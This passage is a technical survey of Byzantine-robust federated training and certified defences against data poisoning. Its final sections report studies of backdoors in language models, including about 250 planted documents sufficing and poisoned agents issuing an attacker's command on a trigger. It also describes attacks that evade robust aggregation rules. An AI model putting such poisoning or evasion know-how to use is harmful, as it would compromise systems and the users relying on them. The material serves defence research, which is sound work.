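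RandEigen's proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It applies only when fewer than one twelfth of contributors are compromised, and it limits the expected error to √20 × (2/ε + 2) times the honest updates' largest spread in any one direction. At 8% compromised, that factor is 121. It doesn't grow with the number of parameters, but with only 100 contributors the trimmed mean has a better guarantee. The 92 honest updates can vary in at most 91 independent directions, so their total variance is at most 91 times the largest variance in one direction. The trimmed mean's κ is at most 0.63 in this case, which limits its error to √(0.63 × 91), or about 7.5 times the same spread. RandEigen's guarantee becomes the stronger one only with thousands of contributors. For smaller groups, the case for RandEigen rests on the tests, and the main ones compare it with other filters and the mean,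 not with trimming.

Lee and colleagues also point out that limiting the error in each step doesn't rule out every attack, because an attacker might achieve a harmful result without shifting any single update by much.

### Small pushes over many rounds

Gradients from small batches are noisy, so every rule for combining them has to allow some disagreement, and an attacker can stay within it. Suppose each honest gradient has a standard deviation of 1 along some direction. The average of 100 of them has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the compromised contributors can shift the result by 0.1 each round, nobody looking at one round could tell the shift from noise. But noise changes sign from round to round and partly cancels. After 100 rounds the noise adds up to about 1, while a shift that is always in the same direction adds up to 10.

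Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a rule without memory can't prevent this. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the contributors' names in each round, which includes all the medians, the trimmed mean and Krum. For any such method there is a simple training problem on which the final loss stays above the best possible one by at least the order of

δσ²/μ

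where δ is the compromised share, σ² is the variance of the gradients and μ measures how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. Training for longer doesn't reduce this error. A method has to link a contributor's messages across rounds to get below it.

Local momentum makes that link by having each contributor send a running average of its gradients. With β = 0.9, the average mostly covers the last ten or so gradients, and the standard deviation of the honest vectors falls from 1 to 0.23. With β = 0.99, it falls to 0.07. Averaging doesn't shrink a constant push, so a false vector that was one standard deviation from the honest average is now 4.4 standard deviations away with β = 0.9, or 14 with β = 0.99. An attacker can respond by pushing less hard, but then does less damage. The error is at most κ times the honest variance, so reducing the variance lowers that bound.

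Ruan and colleagues find that after a long training run without momentum, the squared length of the gradient settles at a level of order κ(σ² + G²), where G² measures how far the honest contributors' data differ. Momentum removes the σ² term and leaves κG², the error caused by those differences. They also prove that both levels are unavoidable for these methods, given only κ.

Their tests on handwritten digits show the effect even without an attacker. When 17 honest contributors held similar data and computed each gradient from one image, training with robust rules but no momentum did much worse than plain averaging, while adding momentum made it do about as well. Karimireddy and colleagues tested several attacks on a model that classified small photographs, with 5 or 11 of the 25 contributors compromised. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping with momentum did best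 in almost every case.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) later redesigned two of the known attacks to get around centered clipping by using the momentum that the server broadcasts. The proven guarantee for centered clipping is too weak to rule this out. It applies when at most 10% of contributors are compromised, and it limits the squared error to 4,000 times the compromised share times the typical squared distance between two honest vectors. At 10%, the error could be 20 times the typical distance.

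Momentum also helps only if the same contributors are compromised throughout training. If an attacker can control a different group in each round, the lower bound of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy inside a company but much harder in an open training run where strangers come and go.

Even when defenses work, attackers limit how much a group gains from its size. In the convergence rate that Karimireddy and colleagues prove for momentum, the noise term depends on 1/n + δ, where n is the number of contributors and δ is the fraction compromised. With 1,000 contributors, this sum is 0.001 if none are compromised and 0.101 if 10% are, about the same as for ten honest contributors. Constants aside, adding contributors helps little once n is well above 1/δ, unless the newcomers are more trustworthy than the rest.

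### Robust training with Muon

Most of this theory concerns plain gradient steps, but developers of large models have begun to use other optimizers. Muon, introduced in 2024, treats the parameters of each layer as a matrix and adjusts the momentum so that the step is equally large in all of the matrix's main directions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines Muon with robust aggregation. Contributors send their momentum as before, and the server aggregates it with a robust rule before making Muon's adjustment. Because the adjustment fixes the size of the step, a false update can affect the direction of one round's change to the model but cannot make the change larger than a set limit. The paper proves that training converges up to an error that depends on how much the honest contributors differ.

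In the main tests, 25 contributors with very different data, 5 of them compromised, trained a model to sort photographs into ten classes. The server used a version of the geometric median. An adaptive attack lowered accuracy with Muon from 88.0% to 74.0%. With the next best optimizer under that attack, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 41.3%. The two losses were similar, so Muon's lead under attack came mostly from its higher accuracy without one.

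In a fairer comparison, Muon and an alternative optimizer started from the same trained model, so they had nearly equal accuracy without an attack. Under attack, accuracy fell less with Muon than with the alternative, by 0.8 and 1.9 points, though the smaller difference was within the margin of error. This is weak evidence that Muon itself resists attacks.

Average accuracy also didn't reflect all of the damage. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. A stronger attacker, who could test four false updates against the server's rule in each round and choose among them, cut overall accuracy from 88.1% to 36.5%. Under the same attack, accuracy with the plain mean fell to 10.0%, although it had matched or beaten the geometric median against some milder attacks.

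## The accuracy lost when honest contributors differ

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together to read chest X-rays. Nine treat adults and one treats children. All ten are honest, but the children's hospital sends updates unlike the others because children's chests look different. An attacker trying to make the model worse for adults could send the same updates. The model may fail on children if the server discards these updates, but keeping them risks accepting an attack.

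Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, state that nobody can distinguish Byzantine contributors from honest ones with outlying losses. For this reason, some designers include only honest participants in their threat models. *LEAN* (2026) does this for a system that fine-tunes models across devices with poor connections.

A model with a single parameter θ can show this loss of accuracy. Suppose the loss is ½θ² at each of nine adult hospitals and ½(θ − 1)² at one children's hospital. The gradients are then θ at the adult hospitals and θ − 1 at the children's hospital, and the average loss is lowest at θ = 0.1. As the last section explained, a rule that guards against one bad contributor in ten must return the common value whenever nine agree. It therefore returns θ in every round, and training settles at θ = 0, the best value for adults.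 The true average gradient there is −0.1, but the rule returns 0, so further training doesn't change θ.

### Two constants for how much contributors differ

Heterogeneity is the extent to which honest contributors differ because their data differ. Researchers usually measure it by the spread of the contributors' gradients, each computed on all of a contributor's data so that sampling noise plays no part. The most general bound in common use has two constants, G and B:

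(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

H is the set of honest contributors, Lᵢ is the loss of contributor i, L is the average of those losses, and the sum runs over H. The bound has to hold for every θ.

G measures how much the gradients still differ at the best shared model, where their average is zero. In the hospital example, the variance of the gradients is 0.09 at every θ, so G is 0.3 and B is 0.

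B measures disagreement that grows with the average gradient. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that could describe two hospitals, only one of which runs a certain blood test. If θ is the weight the model gives to that test, the gradient is θ at the hospital that runs it and 0 at the other. Both gradients are zero at θ = 0, so G is 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and each hospital's gradient is θ/2 away from it, so the variance equals the squared average gradient and B is 1. This variance grows without limit as θ does, so no value of G alone could bound it. Earlier theory used only G, so it did not cover even ordinary least-squares regression.

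### The error that more training cannot remove

The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's squared error to κ times the variance of the honest updates. If g is the true average gradient, the squared error is therefore at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². Training makes progress while the error is shorter than g. Once the two are equally long, the error can cancel the gradient and training can stall. Setting them equal gives

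‖g‖² = κG² + κB²‖g‖², so ‖g‖² = κG²/(1 − κB²)

This is the error floor. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds or the batch size, so an operator can't lower it by training for longer. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error the same way for B = 0, into a part that persists and a part that shrinks as contributors compute more gradients.

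Ruan and colleagues proved in 2026 that training with momentum reaches a level of this order and that the analysis can't be improved. For any G, B and κ with κB² below 1, they construct a training problem and an aggregation rule with coefficient κ for which training stays at the floor with any of the paper's step sizes and momentum settings. The constructed rule makes the largest error κ allows, in a consistent direction, so training minimises a skewed version of the loss. A real rule with the same κ might do better on a real problem.

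The 2023 lower bound by Allouah and colleagues covers every algorithm, including ones that don't use a rule of this kind. In the form that Gaucher and colleagues give, the squared gradient can remain at

¼ · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

or more, where f of the n contributors are compromised. Putting the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), into the floor formula gives the same expression without the quarter. The table shows that floor for ten contributors, as a multiple of G².

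| Compromised contributors out of 10 | B = 0 | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | no guarantee |
| 4 | 2 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Training can reach the floor even if nobody sends an unusual update. Suppose one of the nine adult hospitals is compromised but keeps sending ordinary adult updates. The server receives the same ten updates as before, so training still settles at θ = 0. The honest hospitals are now eight for adults and one for children, the same split that gave the smallest possible κ in the last section. Their squared average gradient at θ = 0 equals the floor.

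Ruan and colleagues tested robust rules on handwritten digits, with 17 honest contributors who held very different digits and used batches of 64 images. The rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging. Momentum had closed the gap caused by tiny batches, but it made almost no difference here.

### How many attackers a varied group can survive

The floor formula requires κB² to be below 1. With the smallest possible κ, this becomes

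f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give a guarantee once the compromised share reaches this limit. The limit is one half at B = 0, one third at B = 1 and one sixth at B = 2, so a group of 30 could tolerate at most 14, 9 or 4 compromised members respectively.

The limit falls because honest contributors without relevant data can't counteract a compromised one. Suppose one of three hospitals is compromised. The first sends gradients that pull θ towards 0, the second sends gradients that pull it towards 1,000, and the third doesn't run the blood test, so its gradient is always 0. Either of the first two could be the compromised one, and in both cases the two honest hospitals are a pair like the one above, with B = 1. The server can't tell the two cases apart, so any value it chooses is wrong by at least 500 in one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number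 can make the error arbitrarily large.

If only one of five honest hospitals runs the test, B is 2, and a single attacker among the six hospitals can do the same. The other four honest hospitals contribute nothing to this parameter.

### When a rule discards a minority

Robust rules have failed on less common data even in tests with no attackers. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest contributors who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, because their models had learned only the two or three most common digits. When the contributors' data were similar, all three robust rules reached at least 97.7%.

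The last section described a similar failure, caused by computing each gradient from one image, which larger batches fix. They don't help here, because a contributor who holds only sevens computes every update from sevens alone, whatever the batch size.

An attacker can make the imbalance worse. In the mimic attack, every compromised contributor copies the update of one honest contributor. A filter can't remove the copies without also removing the original. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 5 compromised contributors out of 25.

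| Rule | Accuracy under the mimic attack, similar data | Accuracy under the mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

The mean did best because the attack's copies only give one honest contributor's update six of the 25 votes. The medians and Krum are designed to find the most typical update, and the copies change which update that is.

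### Bucketing and mixing

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, splits them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. On average, this divides the variance between honest inputs by s.

Suppose four honest contributors send −1 and six send 1. The average is 0.2, but the median is 1. Pairing the values at random might give bucket averages of −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, whose median is 0, much closer to the overall average.

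The drawback of bucketing is that one compromised update spoils its whole bucket. Three attackers in different buckets can control the median of five bucket averages, whereas controlling the median of the original ten updates would have taken five. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that, for large groups, buckets of two lower the worst-case breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25. They also measured the effect on handwritten digits, with 20 contributors whose data differed moderately. When attackers sent very large false updates, the rules with bucketing failed once more than 4 contributors were compromised, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least 6.

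The benefit also depends on how the shuffle happens to group the inputs. If it pairs like with like, the bucket averages in the example are −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, and the median is 1 again. In their paper on nearest-neighbour mixing, Allouah and colleagues point out that bucketing is therefore not guaranteed to reduce heterogeneity in any given round, and that attackers have their best opportunity in the rounds when it doesn't.

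Mixing replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, so it does not depend on luck in this way. It takes more computation, because the server must compare every pair of updates. Wang and colleagues show that mixing improves the proven bound when the compromised share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), where κ is the value for the rule without mixing. This threshold is less than one ninth for every κ. In their tests, mixing helped well above the threshold, and accuracy stayed high with 9 of 20 contributors compromised. But when they fixed the compromised share at 30% and made the honest contributors' data differ more, mixing stopped working, because the nearest neighbours of an honest update increasingly included false ones.

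Their own rule drops every update beyond a cut-off distance, whereas centered clipping would only shorten it. With 7 of 20 contributors compromised, the rule's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 91.5%, compared with 65.0% for Krum, the next best. The rule works well for the majority, but an honest contributor with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, would have no influence if its update fell beyond the cut-off.

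Bucketing and mixing can't help the children's hospital in the one-parameter example either. Nine of the ten updates agree, so any rule that guards against one attacker has to return their common value, regardless of any earlier steps.

### Sharing only part of the model

Another approach is to let each contributor keep part of the model to itself. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), contributors jointly train the layers that turn an input into useful features, and each fits its own final layer on its own data. The server applies a robust rule only to updates of the shared layers, and an attacker cannot directly alter an honest contributor's final layer. The hospitals could share the layers that detect edges and shadows in X-rays, while the children's hospital keeps its own final layer for turning those features into a diagnosis.

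The proof removes the error floor caused by heterogeneity, and the remaining error shrinks with more training and more data. It assumes that some shared set of features fits every honest contributor's data, up to noise, that training starts close to that set, and that κ is small enough.

In the image tests, each round had 50 honest and 5 compromised contributors. On handwritten characters sorted by writer, one common model reached 70% to 73% accuracy, while models with personal final layers reached about 92%. The gain was larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where accuracy under the mimic attack rose from about 47% to 88%. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because each contributor held only two of the ten classes and was tested on its own kind of data, so a personal layer had a much easier task than a common one. In a test of predicting exam scores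 from 139 schools, with 20 honest and 5 compromised contributors per round, the error fell by 3.5% to 17.7%.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Most robust rules need a value for f, and operators have to guess it. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out what a wrong guess costs. If the guess f̂ is below the true number f, training can diverge. If f̂ is at least f, the squared gradient can stay at

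f̂ · G²/(n − f − f̂)

and no rule that guards against f̂ attackers can promise less. With 16 contributors and no attackers, this is 0.07G² for a guess of 1, 0.33G² for a guess of 4 and 0.78G² for a guess of 7.

They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 16 contributors, using the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. Some runs had no compromised contributors, and the others had 4, which sent random noise.

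| Attackers guarded against | Very different data, no attack | Very different data, 4 attackers | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Underestimating the number of attackers by one was almost as bad as having no protection. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 1.8 points when contributors' data were similar and by 10.9 points when they were very different. An operator who is unsure of the number should therefore guess high, although this loses a lot of accuracy when contributors differ widely.

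With very different data and a guess of 4, accuracy was higher under attack than without one, probably because the rule always discards eight of the sixteen values for each parameter. When four of those values are extreme noise, fewer of the discarded values are honest.

The table also gives a rough idea of how likely an attack must be for protection to be worthwhile. With similar data, a guess of 4 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points compared with no protection if nobody attacks, and raises it by 65.8 points if four contributors do. Protection therefore raises expected accuracy once the chance of such an attack exceeds about 3%. With very different data, the loss is 17.1 points and the gain is 44.6, so the chance has to exceed 28%. This calculation ignores that an operator would notice a model with 10% accuracy and could train again, which makes protection less valuable. It also ignores that a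 subtler attack than random noise might do lasting harm that nobody notices, which makes protection more valuable.

### Attackers who control only data

Someone who can only plant false training examples has less freedom than a Byzantine contributor, who can send any update. Earlier theoretical work found that both kinds of attacker raise the loss on the honest training data by about the same amount. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the two attackers affect generalization differently, where generalization is how well a model's performance carries over to new data.

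They measure uniform stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one honest training example. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do well on them and badly on new ones. They study a rule that averages the subset of n − f updates with the smallest variance in its most variable direction, where n is the number of contributors and f is the number compromised. Poisoned data add a term of order f/(n − f) to the instability, while Byzantine updates add one of order √(f/(n − 2f)) when at least a third of the contributors are compromised. In the problem they construct, the ratio of the generalization error under Byzantine updates to the error under poisoned data is of order 2 when a third are compromised and grows to about √n/2 near one half, which is about 16 for 1,000 contributors.

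Suppose, for example, that three of nine contributors are Byzantine and that no genuine gradient can lie outside the range from −1 to 1. Three honest contributors send 1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0. The attackers all send 2, which they could not do if they were limited to false data. The six values with the smallest variance are then the three 1s and the three 2s, so the rule returns 1.5, which is further from the honest average than any honest value.

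Byzantine attackers can also watch the honest updates and react to them. If one particular training example changes, they switch to an enormous value that the rule discards. A single honest record then determines whether the model drifts away or stays near the honest result. An attacker who must choose the poisoned data before training starts can't react this way.

There is less evidence when attackers make up less than a third of the contributors. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for Byzantine contributors in that range. In a simulation with 15 contributors, the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from 1 to 7, but it is still unknown whether the gap below a third is more than a constant factor.

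A company that trains on its own machines with data from strangers therefore has a better guarantee on one part of the error. If 10% of its data sources are compromised and each source feeds one worker, the extra instability is of order 0.11, compared with a best proven limit of order 0.33 for Byzantine workers. The error floor caused by heterogeneity remains, because an attacker can exploit it with plausible data alone.

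An open training run could try to restrict Byzantine contributors to corrupting only their data. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a contributor show that an update came from a dataset fixed in advance, without revealing the data. The dataset may still be poisoned, so the server would also need a robust rule.

### Whether the price is necessary

Ruan and colleagues call the accuracy that robust rules lose without an attack the "necessary cost" of their ability to defend. In the usual model, where the server sees only updates and any f contributors may be hostile, there are provably problems on which every method loses accuracy.

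The opposing view is that real training is seldom so bad. Allouah and colleagues described the guarantees available in 2023 as "extremely conservative" and often at odds with experiments. In one of their tests, 7 honest contributors each held a single, different data point and 3 others were compromised. Training with mixing and a trimmed mean succeeded, although earlier theory could not explain why. Their newer condition can also be too strict if an operator has to rely on general bounds for B. Gaucher and colleagues give a worst-case limit on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L/μ is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest. For a ratio of 100 the limit is 198, and the condition would allow fewer than one contributor in 200 to be compromised. B may be far smaller for an actual group of contributors.

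*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) defends the severe model with the first section's argument that protection against the strongest attackers also covers weaker ones. That argument does not account for the accuracy lost. In the CIFAR-10 test, guarding against four attackers lowered accuracy by 17 points when contributors had very different data, even though no attackers were present.

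The proofs also assume that the server has no other information. If it had a few labelled X-rays of children, it could check whether the tenth hospital's update improves the model on them. Chen and colleagues note that this isn't always possible, because such samples may resemble contributors' private data.

The two views disagree mostly about how much accuracy the robust rule loses, and an operator can measure that on its own data. It can train twice with contributors it trusts, once with the mean and once with the robust rule, and compare the accuracy. The operator should check the result separately for each contributor, because an average loss of two points could mean that the model no longer works for the children's hospital.

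## Splitting the training data and taking a vote

About 250 planted documents are enough to put a backdoor into a language model, whether it has 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test this (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The planted documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

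Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Under that assumption, attacks get harder as training sets grow. If a fixed number is enough, a larger training set gives no protection, and it may well include more pages that strangers can edit.

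The bounds in earlier sections, which depend on the share of bad data, don't rule out this attack because they apply to results that all the data help to determine, such as a mean. Honest text hardly ever contains the trigger, so a model learns what should follow the trigger almost entirely from the planted documents.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a similar weakness in agents, models that run commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, and the backdoor survived further training on clean data. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 52% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13% at 0.6 billion. With the weaker trigger, as few as 2,500 poisoned documents still affected 1.4% of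 prompts, though in a single training run. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their percentage matters more.

### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence whose protection is measured by the number of planted examples rather than their percentage of the training data. It splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every answer. Each example goes into only one shard, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote.

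A hash function, a fixed formula that turns each example into a number, determines which shard the example goes to. The choice must depend only on the example itself. If the operator assigned examples to shards in rotation, adding one at the front would move all the later ones to different shards and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the operator trains each model on its examples in sorted order with a fixed random seed.

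Suppose the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. The worst that one change can do is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k, so the winner stays ahead if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Splitting the data and taking a vote gives a certificate, a proof that no attack with up to a given number of changes can alter the answer. With 100 shards and a vote of 70 to 30, 19 changes leave the winner ahead by at least 51 to 49, but 20 could produce a tie. The certificate covers 19 changes, or 20 if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner. The decision's flip count may be much higher, because a real attacker may need several examples to change one model's vote.

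A change here means adding or removing one example. Editing an example counts as two changes, because the edited version may land in a different shard. A certificate for 19 changes therefore covers only 9 edits.

As with the loan decision, the operator can rely on the certificate even if the data are already poisoned, as long as the attacker made at most k changes. The certificate also covers a question that contains a trigger, because the models vote on it as they would on any other.

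### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) measured this effect on the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote gets right with a certificate for the stated number of changes.

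| Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified accuracy, 10 changes | Certified accuracy, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.2% | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |

Ten changes are 0.02% of the 50,000 training images. A unanimous vote of 50 models can withstand at most 25 changes. Certifying a prediction against larger attacks therefore requires more shards, which leaves fewer images in each.

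Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less on easy tasks. Levine and Feizi split 60,000 handwritten digits into 3,000 shards of about 20 images each and trained a model on each shard. A single model was right only half the time, but the models' mistakes were spread over different digits, and the vote was right 93.4% of the time. For half of the test images, the vote was correct and certified not to change with up to 509 changes to the training data.

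Splitting the training data lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. One model trained on all of them reached 52.5% accuracy, while voting reached 35.9% with 3 shards and 18.3% with 16. With 16 shards, the operator would lose 34 points of accuracy for certified protection against at most 8 changes to the 1.28 million images.

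The computing requirements were more reasonable. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of shards grew, and total training time fell from 5.3 hours for the single model to 2.9 hours for 16 shards. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

Accuracy also falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, which are assumed to be clean, and use its own shard only for the labels. With 1,000 shards, Levine and Feizi's vote reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images the answer was correct and guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 flipped labels.

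### Overlapping shards and run-offs

Wang, Levine and Feizi obtained stronger certificates by letting the shards overlap. In one of their tests, they trained 1,600 models instead of 50, each still on a fiftieth of the data, and each example went to 32 models. One example could therefore still affect only a fiftieth of the models. The benefit comes from knowing how those 32 models vote. Switching a vote from the winner to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, but corrupting a model that already votes for the runner-up can't cut it any further.

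Suppose each example reaches 1% of the models, the overall vote is 70% to 30%, and every group of models that shares an example splits the same way. Taking over a group then cuts the lead by 1.4 times the group's size instead of twice, so the answer survives 28 changes, compared with 19 for separate shards. Real groups split less evenly, and the certificate must hold even if the attacker picks the groups that cut the lead most. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy without an attack hardly changed. This required training and running 32 times as many models.

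A run-off election can widen the winner's lead without extra models. After the first vote, every model chooses between the two leading answers. If 100 models split 50, 30 and 20 over three answers, the first answer leads by 20. If 14 of the 20 models that chose the third answer prefer the first to the second, the run-off vote is 64 to 36 and the lead grows to 28. The certificate must also account for an attack on the first vote that changes which answers reach the run-off.

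Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, tried run-offs on language models with 20 shards. They measured how often the first token of an answer had a certificate for 9 changes. A run-off raised this from 46% to 62% of prompts for OLMo-1B, a small open model, and from 10% to 42% for Gemma2-2B.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on every defence. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular test case right, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. At that level of poisoning, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average.

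They prove the conjecture for three simplified kinds of classification. In one, the m possible inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can learn an input's label only from an example of that input. Getting one takes about m random examples. A training set of N examples contains about N/m copies of each input, and an attacker who alters every copy of one input controls the learner's answer for it.

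If the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as possible, splitting and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With N/n shards, each model has the n examples it needs, so most models vote correctly and the correct answer leads by a fixed fraction of the number of shards.

The conjecture also suggests that using models that need less data can make the vote more robust. The paper tests this by training on automatically altered copies of the images, such as rotated or recoloured ones. Models trained this way needed half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. With correspondingly more shards, the vote withstood about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

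The conjecture concerns one test case at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that considering cases separately may exaggerate the threat to overall accuracy, because harming different test cases may require different poisoned examples. Certified accuracy is also conservative, because it is calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget against each test image separately. Wang, Levine and Feizi found that this made little difference for a single change on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards. Certified accuracy was 67.9%, and no single change could push accuracy on the whole test set below 68.8%. Considering cases separately is right for a backdoor, because the attacker cares only about inputs with the trigger.

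### When fewer shards protect better

The standard certificate assumes that one planted example can change a model's vote to anything, but most attacks need more than one. Wang and Feizi planted 32 mislabelled images with a visible black patch among 1.28 million photographs. The attack worked on 70% of patched test images with a single model, but on only 23% with a vote across 16 shards, even though 32 planted images are far more than a 16-shard vote can be certified against. Each shard held about two of the planted images, too few for most of the models to learn the patch. With 384 planted images, the attack worked 98% of the time on the single model and 97% on the vote.

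*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker must flip in each shard to change that model's vote, rather than assuming that one is enough. It then finds the smallest combination of flips across shards that changes the overall result.

Suppose ten models vote 9 to 1, and changing any one of the nine majority votes takes 50 flips. An attacker would have to change four votes even to force a tie, which takes 200 flips, but the standard certificate covers only 3.

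Larger shards can make each model harder to change, which sometimes matters more than having many votes. With strong regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual examples closely, the median correctly classified CIFAR-10 image was certified against 219 flips with 10 shards and 173 with 1,000. For handwritten digits, the figures were 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularization, more shards gave better protection. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than any vote.

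These results weaken the case for using hundreds of shards, but they cover only attackers who flip labels. The main results also assume infinitely wide networks, so they hold only approximately for real ones. They don't contradict the lethal dose conjecture, which concerns attackers who can add or remove whole examples and is stated only up to a constant factor.

### Certificates for generated text

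A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose the shards' models vote on every token, and the leads for the first four tokens are large enough to survive 12, 9, 3 and 11 changes. The figure of 11 for the fourth token applies only if the first three tokens stay the same. An attacker who can make 4 changes might alter the third token, and the models would then continue a different sentence.

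Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify a passage only up to the smallest number of changes certified for any of its tokens, which is 3 here. With 3 changes the attacker can't alter the first token, so the models vote on the second from the same preceding text. The same is then true of the third and fourth tokens.

They call a passage stable if the attacker can't change any of its tokens. Users often don't need a guarantee that strong, since starting an answer with "To" instead of "You" breaks stability but harms nobody. Validity is narrower and means that the attacker can't make the system produce a particular harmful output, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

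Validity can survive many more changes than stability. Suppose 100 models split 50, 45 and 5 over three possible tokens, and the third would begin the harmful advice. Three changes put the second token ahead and break stability. To make the third token win, the attacker needs 29 changes, which bring the split to 33, 33 and 34.

The table shows the average number of tokens at the start of an answer that had each kind of certificate. The model is OLMo-1B, which Ghitu and Wicker trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, with the data split into 20 shards.

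| Changes to the data | Stable tokens | Stable tokens with a run-off | Tokens with validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 19.3 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

A validity certificate covers only the outputs the operator has listed. An attacker who can't make the model produce a listed harmful sentence might still get it to produce a paraphrase. Tool calls, in which a model triggers an action in another program, suit this approach better because the number of valid calls is limited. The operator can treat every call except the chosen one as harmful.

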